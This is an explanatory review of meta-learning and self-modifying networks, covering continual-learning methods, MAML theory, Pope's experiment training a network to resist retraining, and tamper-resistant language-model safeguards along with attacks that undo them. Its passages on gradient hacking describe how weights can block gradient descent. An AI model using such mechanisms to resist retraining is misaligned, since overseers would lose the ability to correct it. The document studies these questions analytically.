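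Behrouz and colleagues describe an intermediate design in which all the projections adapt but share one target, v(t), instead of generating their own. They say this design lacks self-modification. The table also leaves out this design, which would be the most informative comparison. The gains from changing keys and values could therefore come from adaptation in general and not from self-generated targets.

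The continual-learning results, by contrast, come from the continuum memory. The researchers took Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, made their existing feedforward blocks updatable at different speeds, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The models kept ordinary attention and had no self-modifying layer. On three text classification tasks that introduced new classes over time, they outperformed both in-context learning and methods designed to prevent forgetting.

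In another test, a model learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost most of its ability to translate them when it learned one after the other. A version with three additional memory levels did nearly as well as ordinary in-context learning had done on each language separately. Behrouz and colleagues caution that forgetting is not solved in general, since a network with limited capacity has to discard something to store new information.

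### Attempts to reproduce Hope

Two independent projects have rebuilt Hope, but neither has confirmed these results at full scale. In *HOPE*, the developer smallhours19 trained a version with 30.6 million parameters on 0.3 billion bytes of text. The model recalled information hidden earlier in a text, outperforming a control by 2.59 bits per byte at 1,000 bytes and 2.10 at 6,600. The developer states that no official code or weights exist and that the reproduction includes stability devices the original paper does not mention.

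The other project, *Nested Learning Reproduction*, checks that the update rules work as described and is not meant to match the published scores. For stability, its outer loop does not differentiate through the weight changes made while reading by default, so it cannot calculate how those changes affect later errors. An experimental mode restores that calculation on a single processor. *On Memory* notes that developers typically make a similar compromise in Titans by cutting off the gradients of gradients that the memory's updates require, which biases the training signal.

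### Why self-referential updates can become unstable

Peng and colleagues studied the stability problem directly with VisionHOPE, a model that reads each image as a sequence of patches in four directions. It omits Hope's continuum memory and uses a single matrix for each of the key, value and content memories, and a single row of numbers each for learning rate and retention. Training broke down when the researchers used Hope's update without further limits.

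The cause is visible once the self-generated targets are written into the equation. Every memory changes by the same multiplication:

M_□(t) = M_□(t−1) T(t)

T(t) = α I − η k ⊗ k − η (k − v) ⊗ k

The first two terms of T retain and correct old content. The last is what Peng and colleagues call the self-referential injection. If T can make a vector longer, it can make the memories grow, and this is certain to be possible when:

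η ‖k‖ ‖2k − v‖ > 1 + α

The double bars denote a vector's length. Suppose k has length 1, v = −k and α = 0.9. Then 2k − v has length 3, and any η above about 0.63 meets the condition. With η = 0.8, the memory's response to this key is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.5.

The growth then accelerates because VisionHOPE limits keys to a length of 1 but does not limit values. A larger value memory therefore produces a longer v and a stronger next write. In a one-dimensional version of this example, with the same input repeated and η and α held constant, the factors would be −1.5, −1.9, −3.0 and −7.5.

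Peng and colleagues added two controls on the learning rate. The first, a soft cap, limits the injection:

η_cap = (1 − α) / ‖k − v‖

η′ = η_cap (1 − exp(−η / η_cap))

The full formula adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. This function leaves small learning rates almost unchanged and keeps large ones below η_cap. In the example, k − v has length 2, so the cap is 0.05. A learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.009, while 0.8 becomes almost exactly 0.05, which changes the factor from −1.5 to 0.75. The second control, a spectral clamp, caps the learning rate at 2α / ‖k‖².

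With both controls, the retaining part of T can multiply a vector's length by at most α, and the injection adds less than 1 − α to that factor. The combined factor is always below 1, so no memory can grow beyond the size of its starting state, which the outer loop trained. The cap also forces a trade-off between keeping and writing, since raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the maximum learning rate to a tenth of its previous value.

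Only the soft cap mattered in practice. Without it, the calculations diverged early in training. Removing the clamp did not change accuracy, and the clamp affected only 0.0044 percent of updates in the full model. In a version with a hard cut-off instead of the soft cap, about half of all updates reached the limit, so the trained network regularly produced learning rates larger than the proof allows.

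### What self-modification added in VisionHOPE

On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test with 1,000 classes, VisionHOPE models with 27, 53 and 91 million parameters classified 84.1, 85.2 and 85.6 percent of images correctly. They matched or beat every model in the comparison, with leads of at most 0.2 points. In a simpler architecture that processes the image at a single resolution, the three sizes scored 78.4, 82.3 and 83.4 percent, with leads of 0.4 to 0.7 points.

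Peng and colleagues then fixed some of the memories in the 22-million-parameter version of the simpler architecture. Accuracy fell from 82.3 percent to 81.9 with fixed keys and values, to 82.0 with fixed learning rate and retention, and to 81.7 with all four fixed. Only the content memory still changed in the last version, so the 0.6-point drop measures the small benefit of self-modification more directly than any result in the Hope experiments.

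The learning rates also varied across each image. The model often wrote most strongly at prominent objects, although nobody had specified where it should do so. Researchers can record the learning rate at every step, as they can with the plasticity signal in Backpropamine.

But VisionHOPE's memories are not free to change independently. They all change by the same multiplication, so each one always equals its starting state times a single shared matrix. Everything that one part of the layer learns while scanning an image therefore fits into one 16-by-16 matrix. The network cannot change how it computes keys without also changing its learning rates, unless the starting states happen to allow it. Hope's two-layer memories do not have to follow this pattern, but the stability proof does not cover them.

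## Networks trained to protect what they have already learned

The cap on VisionHOPE's learning rate forces a trade-off between keeping old content and writing new content, and any network that keeps learning faces a similar one. When ordinary gradient descent trains a network on one task and then on another, the network usually loses much of what it learned first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the update rule reduces the error only on the current examples, even when doing so damages earlier learning. Lack of space is usually not the cause, since the same network can often learn both tasks if it trains on them together.

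Hand-designed methods for preventing forgetting often restrict which weights can change. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Two research groups instead trained the protection with an outer loop. One used a self-referential matrix, which changes its own weights. The other built ANML, in which ordinary gradient descent changes the weights and a second network influences which ones change.

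### A loss that scores the earlier task again

In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber call their method Automated Continual Learning (ACL). They replace the attention in a small transformer with self-referential matrices. The network reads labelled pictures from task A and then from task B, rewriting these matrices after each picture. In most experiments a task has five classes with 15 examples each, so the network reads 75 pictures per task.

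Let W_A stand for the weights after task A and W_AB for the weights after both tasks. The outer loop minimises:

L = −log p(A; W_A) − log p(B; W_AB) − log p(A; W_AB)

Here p(A; W_A) is the probability that the network, with weights W_A, assigns to the correct label of a new picture from task A. The first two terms reward the network for learning each task. The last, the retention term, rewards it for still performing well on task A after it has learned task B.

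If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the terms are 0.11, 0.22 and 1.61 using natural logarithms, and the loss is 1.94. The 0.2 is no better than guessing among five classes. Without the retention term, the loss would be only 0.33, and forgetting task A would not increase it. The retention term depends on every write the network made during task B, so the outer loop can trace the forgetting back to those writes and adjust the starting weights W(0) so that the writes do less damage. Because the loss scores every task learned so far after each new one, it has six terms for three tasks and 15 for five.

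Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber trained the same network with and without the retention term. The table gives each version's accuracy on the first task before and after it learned the second. FC100 is a set of colour photographs, and random guessing would score 20 percent.

| First task, then second | Without the term, before (%) | Without the term, after (%) | With the term, before (%) | With the term, after (%) |
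|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, then Mini-ImageNet | 97.6 | 22.9 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, then Omniglot | 52.1 | 20.4 | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| FC100, then Mini-ImageNet | 49.7 | 21.3 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, then FC100 | 55.1 | 21.7 | 59.9 | 53.0 |

Without the term, the network learned the second task normally but forgot the first almost completely. It had the same ability to rewrite itself with and without the term, so that ability alone did not protect what it had already learned.

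In one training run without the retention term, the network first became able to learn Omniglot tasks. It also remembered them, because it was not yet learning anything from Mini-ImageNet that could overwrite them. After about 2,800 training steps, it began to learn Mini-ImageNet tasks too, and its memory of Omniglot got worse. The researchers conclude that gradient descent tends to find learning algorithms that erase old knowledge, probably because these are easier to find than algorithms that preserve it.

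The protection carried over to some datasets that were not part of training. When a network trained with the retention term learned MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its accuracy on the digits rose from 75.4 to 81.5 percent. The accuracy of a network trained without the term fell from 71.1 to 43.7 percent.

### Scores against hand-designed methods

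Split-MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In the easier version, the network only has to classify a picture as the first or second digit of its pair, so guessing scores 50 percent. In the harder version, it must pick from all ten digits, and a network that can still classify only the last pair scores about 20 percent.

The scores for hand-designed methods on all five tasks come from *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The comparison also includes two meta-learning systems. OML, from *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning* (Khurram Javed and Martha White, 2019), trains features that suit later learning. GeMCL, from *Generative vs. Discriminative* (Banayeeanzade, Mirzaiezadeh and colleagues, 2021), uses a generative classifier, which models what each class looks like.

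| Method | Two possible answers (%) | Ten possible answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (ordinary gradient-based training) | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 71.0 | 24.2 |
| OML, with tuned settings | 73.6 | 34.2 |
| GeMCL | 63.8 | 79.0 |
| ACL, trained on two-task sequences | 72.2 | not applicable |
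| ACL, trained further on five-task sequences | 84.5 | 84.3 |

The fully trained ACL network did best in both versions, but it had an advantage over the hand-designed methods because it had already trained on many tasks made from Omniglot's handwritten characters, which resemble digits. OML and GeMCL had also trained on Omniglot, so ACL's 5.3-point lead over GeMCL in the harder version is a fairer measure of its strength.

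The researchers also used MNIST pictures to choose which saved copy of the network to test. In the easier version, the score fell to 81.6 percent when they chose using pictures of clothing instead, and to 75.2 percent when they used CIFAR-10.

None of the methods in the table could store old pictures and train on them again. Hsu and colleagues found that simple approaches, including this kind of rehearsal, could do about as well as the mainstream methods of the time. Training on all the tasks together gives nearly 100 percent, so ACL recovered much but not all of what sequential learning loses.

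### Where the learned protection fails

ACL's protection weakened on sequences longer than those used in training. On two-class Omniglot tasks, average accuracy was 92.3 percent for five tasks, 82.0 for ten and 67.6 for twenty. Extra examples could also lower accuracy. On the harder version of Split-MNIST, a network trained with five examples per class scored 74.6 percent when given five and 65.5 percent when given 15. Accuracy also depended on the kind of image. Further training on Omniglot, with the final copy chosen using MNIST, lowered accuracy on a split version of CIFAR-10 from 65.3 to 55.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

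In a revealing test, a network trained on two-task sequences had to learn four tasks in a row:

| Task, in order | Learned alone (%) | After all four tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 0 to 4 | 75.4 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.6 | 47.5 |
| MNIST digits 5 to 9 | 63.0 | 32.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 54.8 | 31.2 |

The network retained most of what it had learned about the first two tasks but learned the last two poorly. Its accuracy on the third task was 33.7 percent immediately after learning it, so later forgetting cannot explain the low score. A network trained without the retention term reached 56.5 percent on the third task at the same point, but its accuracy on the first task had dropped to 26.5 percent. Outside its training conditions, the ACL network's retention of old content seems to have impaired new learning. A network's writes can therefore obstruct learning that its engineers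 want, even if the network has no purpose of its own.

A stronger image model did not remove the limits. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber attached self-referential layers to a large, frozen pretrained vision model and tested the combined system on five two-class tasks from CIFAR-100. The system scored 68.3 percent, while two methods that adapt pretrained models through learned prompts had scored 83.9 and 86.5 percent on the harder, full-size version of the test. The ACL network scored only 67.6 percent on one of the five tasks even when that was the only task, so forgetting was only part of the problem.

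The loss explains why the network learned to protect earlier tasks, but not how its writes do this. The researchers also tried to find out how, but even the small network they examined had 128 separate matrices to plot over time, and they found the learned algorithm very hard to interpret.

### How ANML's gate affects the gradient

*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) introduced ANML (A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm), which uses two networks. A prediction network classifies pictures, and ordinary gradient descent changes its weights as new pictures arrive. A gating network receives the same pictures and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature that enters the prediction network's last layer. The gating network's weights stay fixed in the inner loop.

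*Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020), which adapts ANML to text, writes the design as:

f(x) = g( e(x) · h(x) )

Here e stands for the early layers of the prediction network, h for the gating network and g for the last layer. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its own gate value. For a single output y, with features a, gate values m and last-layer weights w, this becomes:

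y = Σ w_i m_i a_i

If the loss is half the squared error, its gradients are:

∂L/∂w_i = (y − target) m_i a_i

∂L/∂a_i = (y − target) w_i m_i

The gate value m_i affects both the network's output and its learning. If m_i is 0, the feature does not affect the output, so changing its weight would not affect the error and the gradient for that weight is 0. No correction passes back through that feature to the early layers either.

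Suppose a picture has the features (2, 2) and the gate values (1, 0.1), and both last-layer weights are 0.5. The output is 1.1. If the target is 2.1, the error is −1 and the gradients are −2 and −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and 0.52, and the output rises by 0.404. A second picture with the same features but the gate values (0.1, 1) also starts with an output of 1.1, but it rises by only 0.08. Without gates, the last layer would receive the same input for both pictures, so any weight change would affect both outputs equally.

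This is the same kind of interference that affects keys in a fast weight memory. The gradient step for the last layer is the outer product of the error and the gated features, so the gated features work like a key.

A network could instead lower the learning rate of particular weights, but Beaulieu and colleagues argue that this would not be enough. If a network stored chess and cycling in separate weights, learning one would not damage the other, but both sets of weights could still send signals to the muscles at once. Gating the network's activity reduces both the damage to earlier learning and the interference between signals.

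### Learning 600 characters in sequence

ANML's outer loss comes from OML. In each round of training, the researchers picked one of 963 Omniglot characters and randomized the last-layer weights leading to its output. The prediction network then took one gradient step on each of 20 images of that character. The outer loop measured the error on those 20 images and on a "remember set" of 64 random images from all the training characters. It then differentiated through the 20 steps to adjust the gating network and the prediction network's starting weights. The loss was therefore higher if learning the new character damaged the network's knowledge of others.

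After 20,000 rounds, the researchers tested the network on 600 new characters. It trained on one character at a time, seeing 15 images of each and each image only once, for 9,000 gradient steps in all. Only the last layer could change. The network then classified new images of all 600 characters.

| System | Accuracy after 600 characters (%) |
|---|---|
| OML | 18.2 |
| OML, changing only the last layer | 44.2 |
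| ANML | 63.8 |
| ANML, with the training images shuffled | 71 |

Guessing would score less than 0.2 percent. Shuffling removes the problem of sequential learning, and compared with shuffled training, forgetting reduced ANML's accuracy by only about a tenth. Freezing most of the network contributed a lot to this result. When the whole prediction network could change during the test, accuracy fell to 31.5 percent.

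The gating network learned to distinguish characters. A simple classifier that compared only gate values identified new characters with 70.9 percent accuracy, versus 24.3 percent when the gating network had random weights. The gates also reduced the share of active features from 52.8 to 5.9 percent. These measurements fit the idea that different characters use different weights, but they don't prove that the gates prevented forgetting.

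### The gates were not necessary

Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023), a group that included some of the same researchers, tested this directly in *Reset It and Forget It*. They rebuilt ANML and obtained 67 percent accuracy on the 600 characters. Accuracy was still 67 percent when they removed the gating network, but it fell to about 42 percent when they stopped resetting the last-layer weights during training.

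Frati and colleagues suggest that the resets, which had seemed a minor detail, force the early layers to develop features that a newly initialised last layer can learn from quickly, as the test requires. With resets, even ordinary training on shuffled images reached 56.4 percent, which was higher than meta-learning without them.

OML's low score was also misleading. Javed and White later fixed a bug in their code and reported that OML then matched ANML, according to *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*. OML has no gates, yet even in the 2020 tests only 3.9 percent of its features were active for a typical image. The calculation showing that a gate scales the gradient still holds, but the 600-character result is no longer good evidence that a network with learned gates protects memories better than an ordinary network trained the same way.

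### A network that turns down its own learning

A newer design puts the gate on the weight changes themselves. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, use a control network that receives the main network's activity and a signal for whether its last answer was correct. From these it computes a number m, which scales a Hebbian update much as the signal in Backpropamine does:

P(t+1) = λP(t) + ηm (h_i ⊗ h_(i−1))

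P holds the plastic weights, λ sets how much of them the network keeps, η is the learning rate, and h_i and h_(i−1) are the activities of neighbouring layers.

In one task, the network learned a hidden ranking from pairs of neighbouring items, such as A above B and B above C, and then had to rank pairs it had never seen. In another, it had to work out which items belonged to the same group. When the ranking task came first and the grouping task second, with no indication that the task had changed, a version of the network with two control signals scored 87.7 percent on the ranking and 77.2 percent on the groups. ANML scored 63.0 and 70.0 percent, and elastic weight consolidation scored about 50 percent on both, which is chance level.

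Levine and colleagues also showed the network the same pair many times in a row, which had not happened in its training. The repetition damaged what ANML and OML had learned about other pairs, but AutoHebb's answers stayed accurate. AutoHebb's control signal gradually weakened during the repetition, so the network reduced its own learning in a situation that the outer loop had never scored. A plausible explanation is that making small updates for familiar, correctly answered pairs had lowered the loss in training, and the network continued to do this when a pair was repeated.

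### Where the protection came from

The evidence is clearest for ACL, where removing one term from the outer loss removed the protection. ANML's loss also penalised forgetting, through the remember set, but the published tests did not remove that part alone. The success of resets with shuffled images suggests that generally adaptable features can provide some resistance to forgetting, even when the loss does not measure memory after sequential learning. Either way, the outer training produced the protection, and there is no sign that either network came to aim at protecting its knowledge against that training.

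These networks protect what they learn in the inner loop from later changes in that loop. The outer loop can still change the starting weights, including those that produce the protection. A gradient hacker would have to protect its objective from the outer loop, which neither experiment tested.

A loss can also reward protection without an engineer adding a term for it. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber suggest that the varied text used to train large language models may naturally contain sequences that reward a model for learning something new while remembering something old. They did not test this, but if they are right, a language model could learn to protect earlier content because doing so helps it predict the next word.

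## Starting weights that shape the gradient descent applied to them

A network can influence its own learning without computing any weight changes, because the gradient depends on its current weights. ANML's gates used this effect in one layer. An outer loop can also train all of a network's starting weights to shape this learning, with ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop.

### Starting weights that learn quickly

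Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced the best-known method, MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. For each of many tasks, MAML takes a gradient step on a few examples, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is the starting weights and α is the learning rate. It then measures the loss L(θ′) on new examples from the same task. The outer loop adjusts θ to reduce the sum of these losses over all the tasks, so only the network's performance after the step counts. In one test, each task was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift. A network trained with MAML could fit a new wave from five points, and it predicted the whole wave correctly even when all the points lay in one half of the range. A network with ordinary pretraining could not adapt to so few points.

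### One gradient step can approximate any learning algorithm

MAML always updates weights by gradient descent, and its outer loop trains only the starting weights. Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that this is, in principle, no more restrictive than letting a network compute its own updates. For any learning algorithm, a suitable deep network has starting weights from which a single gradient step approximates that algorithm. Here a learning algorithm means any continuous function that takes training examples and a new input and returns a prediction.

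One step of gradient descent can have almost any result. Suppose, for example, that a network multiplies its input by a weight w, which starts at 0, and passes the product through a fixed function h. At 0, h has a value of 0 and a slope of 1. The training example has an input of 1 and a label of 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for w is −3, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.3. The network now outputs h(0.3), which can be any number. If h(0.3) is 3, the network has learned the label in one step. If h(0.3) is 0, its output has not changed, and if h(0.3) is −3, the step has raised the loss from 4.5 to 18. The gradient is the same in all three cases, because it depends on h only through its value and slope at 0.

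Finn and Levine's construction also separates these two roles. Before the step, the network outputs 0, and the gradient carries information about the label back into the middle layers. After the step, a different part of the output function turns the stored information into a prediction. They point out that this works even if "the gradient points in the wrong direction". But the construction depends on the step having a definite size. A small enough gradient step cannot raise the loss, so h has to bend within the distance that one step covers.

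The network must be deep because one gradient step can store only a little information in each layer. For a single training example, the gradient for a weight matrix is an outer product of two vectors, like one write to a fast weight memory. Finn and Levine therefore stack many weight matrices and combine their changes.

The theorem has several other conditions:

- The units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
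- The network has an extra trained input that starts at 0 and changes during the step. Without it, the construction could not treat the training input and the new input differently.
- The learning rate is not zero, but it is small enough that the derivation can ignore its square.
- The gradient of the loss reveals the label. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, both meet this condition. Absolute error does not, because its gradient shows only whether the output was too high or too low. If the network outputs 0, labels of 3 and 5 produce the same gradient.
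- With several training examples, the algorithm must not depend on their order, since the step uses their average gradient. For squared error with continuous labels, no two examples may have the same input.

The theorem shows that such starting weights exist, but not that training would find them. The construction is also extremely inefficient. In the simplest version of the proof, each layer handles one combination of training input and new input, so if each input could take 100 values, the network would need about 10,000 layers.

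Finn and Levine found some evidence that trained networks use depth in a similar way. They trained networks to learn cubic curves from 40 points in one gradient step, keeping the number of weights at about 40,000 while varying the number of layers. Networks trained with MAML did better with more layers. Networks that received the curve's coefficients directly, and so did not have to learn them from a gradient, needed only one hidden layer.

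Trained starting weights can also affect gradient descent for more steps than the outer loop trained them for. In another experiment, the outer loop trained starting weights from which a network could learn 20 characters in five steps, with one example of each. Finn and Levine then ran 100 steps, and accuracy on new images did not fall. A network trained the same way from random starting weights fitted the 20 examples perfectly but did badly on new images.

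### Pope's network that resisted retraining

The same method can train starting weights to resist learning. In *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope (2021) looked for a network that would output 1 for every input, even after gradient descent training to output sin(x). Pope called f(x) = 1 the meta function and sin(x) the base function.

The network had four layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Each cycle had three parts:

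1. Gradient descent trained the network on sin(x) for 70 to 120 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01, 1,024 examples per step and absolute error as the loss.
2. The program measured how far the retrained network's output was from 1.
3. The outer loop differentiated through all the retraining steps and adjusted the starting weights to reduce that distance.

The outer loss also included the network's distance from 1 before retraining. Training was erratic, and the loss sometimes rose into the hundreds of thousands before settling down.

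When the network started from random weights, its output began to bend towards the sine wave within ten steps. After 100,000 cycles of meta-training, the output stayed a flat line throughout retraining, though it fell from a height of about 1.68 to about 1 over 70 steps. Pope explained that nothing could protect the last layer's bias, the constant that the network adds to its output. The outer loop had found a starting value for the bias that retraining would lower to about the right height.

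The numbers fit this explanation. A sine wave never rises above 1, so while the line is above 1, every example pushes it down. With absolute error, each step then lowers the bias by exactly the learning rate, 0.01, so seventy steps lower it by 0.7, from 1.68 to 0.98. This compensation works only for a particular length of retraining, since further steps would keep lowering the line.

Pope first attributed the resistance to huge weights. Some were larger than 100,000, so steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would hardly change them relative to their size. In the comments, Hubinger asked whether longer training or different training settings would overcome the resistance. Pope then tried 10,000 steps with a learning rate 10,000 times higher, an optimizer called Rprop that adapts the step size for each weight, and a penalty on large weights. The penalty brought the weights down to roughly normal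 sizes, but the network still did not learn the sine wave. Pope withdrew the explanation and concluded that the huge weights were incidental.

Pope found the cause by examining the activations inside the network. Whatever the input, the last set of ReLUs received only negative totals and output 0. The network's output is:

y = Σ w_i ReLU(a_i) + b

Here a_i is the total input to unit i, w_i is that unit's weight in the last layer, and b is the bias. If every a_i is negative, every term in the sum is 0 and y equals b. The gradient for each w_i is also 0, as with a gate value of 0 in ANML. The gradients for the earlier layers are 0 too, because a ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs, so only b can change. A higher learning rate made no difference because it multiplied a gradient of 0.

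### Protecting a part that is in use

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, had suggested a mechanism of this kind in the comments before Pope checked the activations. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity and then applies a trained scale and offset. Gao pointed out that a scale of 0.00001 and an offset of −0.01 would silence a layer of ReLUs. A normalised activity of 3, for example, would become about −0.00997, and the ReLU would output 0. Both numbers are tiny, so a penalty on large weights would not prevent this. Pope found, however, that the network had silenced its units without changing the batch normalisation layers.

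Gao also objected that a ReLU either passes information on, in which case gradient descent can change the weights behind it, or outputs 0, which protects those weights but passes on nothing. So the method protects only parts of a network that do nothing during training, and it could preserve a constant output but not a sine wave. Pope agreed that it worked only for constants. He began the reverse experiment, in which the network would start with the sine wave and resist learning a constant, but posted no results in the discussion.

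A gradient hacker would need to protect an objective that it was already using. Finn and Levine's theorem covers learning algorithms that ignore their training examples, so it implies that some starting weights produce a sine wave after one gradient step, whatever the examples are. But their network outputs 0 before that step, so the theorem does not show that a network can preserve a function it is already computing. *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long discussion at EleutherAI, an open research group, about building a gradient hacker by hand. The participants found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

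Gao noted that units with two flat regions would be more useful to such a network, because each could pass on one bit of information while blocking the gradient. Abbe and Sandon had already designed a network with such units in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020). Each unit outputs 2 if its total is above 1.5 and −2 if its total is below −1.5. Suppose a unit adds up the outputs of two others and subtracts 2. If both are 2, the total is 2 and the unit outputs 2. If one or both are −2, the total is −2 or −6 and the unit outputs −2. The unit therefore computes a logical AND. The slope is 0 in every case, so gradient descent never changes the unit's incoming weights.

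Abbe and Sandon built any required computation from such units and added a memory that gradient descent can change. Each bit is the sign of a weight. That weight affects the output through two paths, which the fixed part of the network can open or close. The weights on a closed path get no gradient. If a path is open and the network's answer is wrong, the gradient step reverses the sign of every weight along it, including the one that stores the bit. A correct answer produces no gradient, so while learning, the network guesses the label at random and outputs the opposite. It then stores an example only when its guess was right, because only then is its output wrong.

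Gradient descent makes all the changes to this network's weights, but the network's own computation determines which weights change. Abbe and Sandon proved that the network can learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn from a reasonable number of examples, with almost the same accuracy. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

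The design depends on an activation function and starting weights that Abbe and Sandon chose by hand, and on a learning rate matched to the weights so that each step reverses their signs exactly. Small random disturbances do no harm, but larger changes would. If the weights in the AND example shrank by half, the total of 2 would fall to 1, where the activation function is no longer flat and the gradient could change the weights.

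The method also requires training on one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon proved that with large batches and a little noise, no starting weights allow a network of reasonable size to learn certain tasks efficiently. One such task is a version of parity in which the network must find out which bits of the string count. Averaging over many examples mixes together the details that the network would need to store. The result does not contradict Finn and Levine, who assumed exact arithmetic and set no limit on the size of the network. The main effect of large batches on Abbe and Sandon's network would be to take away its control over what it stores. Its fixed part would stay fixed, since an average of zero gradients is zero.

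### Language models that resist fine-tuning

Later researchers trained networks to resist certain further training while remaining useful for other purposes. They wanted to prevent people who download a model from training it for harmful tasks or removing its safeguards.

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a very small language model that read professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify a person's profession but to be hard to retrain to identify the person's gender. The outer loop trained the model on professions. It also simulated up to 16 steps of training on gender and adjusted the starting weights so that the model would do worse on gender after those steps. Later attempts to train it on gender, with up to 1,000 steps and a search for the best settings, did no better than training a network from random weights. An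 older method, which removed information about gender without simulating retraining, had no apparent effect. This suggests that the outer loop has to take later gradient steps into account.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar method, TAR, to a model with 8 billion parameters. They first suppressed the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, then trained it to keep that knowledge suppressed during simulated attacks of 64 gradient steps. When the outer loop was set to maximise the attacker's loss, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. When the outer loop rewarded uncertain predictions instead, the resistance eventually lasted for all 64 steps.

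In most of the researchers' own tests, which typically used 500 fine-tuning steps, the model's accuracy on the dangerous subjects stayed close to chance. Its accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. The resistance was less reliable against types of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks.

The researchers also tested whether the method could preserve a model's refusal of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training. Preserving a behaviour the model already uses is closer to what a gradient hacker would have to do than blocking the recovery of suppressed knowledge, but the method was much less effective at it.

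Independent tests were less favourable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 models, including five with added defences, and searched for effective settings for each attack. The attacks made every model much more harmful while preserving most of its abilities. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

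*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes SEAM, a different approach in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities. But *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that SEAM and TAR are both vulnerable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that an attacker who adapts to the defence can efficiently undo any method that works only by slowing down fine-tuning. The huge weights in Pope's first explanation would have been a defence of this type.

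These tests are harsher than ordinary training because the attackers were looking for ways around the protection. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Against this attack, a defence called Booster with tuned settings reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Starting weights can therefore resist some gradient descent, but the protection is unreliable and often makes the model less capable. In all these experiments, engineers chose what to protect and built an outer loop to train the protection.

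### Reading weights without writing them

The networks described so far in this section have no direct access to their own weights. Larsen and Kwa's *Challenge* (2023) defines a network, f(x, θ), that takes its own weights θ as input along with the ordinary input x. Unlike Schmidhuber's 1993 network, it cannot change its weights itself, so all changes to them come from gradient descent.

Some connections in a network that reads its own weights have to share weights. A unit that reads 1,000 weights needs 1,000 connections, and if each connection had its own weight, the rest of the network would add more weights to read.

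When a network reads one of its own weights as an input, that weight's gradient also changes, even if the network writes nothing. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which multiplies both the input x and the copy of w that the network reads. The output is wx + w². With x = 1 and w = 2, the derivative of the output with respect to w is x + 2w = 5. Without the copy, it would be 1. For the same output error, gradient descent would therefore change w five times as much with the copy as without it.

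## Self-modification without an outer gradient

In most of the designs so far, gradient descent trains the starting weights, and the network's own changes disappear when an episode ends. If the changes persist and no gradient corrects them, something else has to remove the harmful ones. In 1993 Schmidhuber suggested testing a network's final weights against the best earlier ones and keeping whichever did better. Several later systems do roughly the same, letting a learner change itself, measuring its reward, and keeping the changes that seem to help.

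### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) applied such a test to a learner that edits its own policy. The policy is a table of probabilities, not a neural network, and the learner uses it to choose its next instruction. Most instructions do arithmetic or move numbers around, but one, IncProb, raises a chosen probability in the table by 15 percent. The learner can use IncProb to make IncProb itself more likely, and so change how often it edits its policy later.

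The learner has a single life with no resets, so every change lasts until the algorithm undoes it. Before each change, the program saves the old probabilities. It also stores tags, which record the time and the total reward so far. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, t′ the time of the latest tag, and t″ the time of the tag before it, or 0 if there is none. When a test runs, the changes made since t′ survive only if:

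(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″)

The algorithm checks whether the reward per unit of time has been higher since the latest tag than since the earlier one. If so, it stores a new tag. If not, it restores the old probabilities, deletes the latest tag and repeats the check for the next pair of tags.

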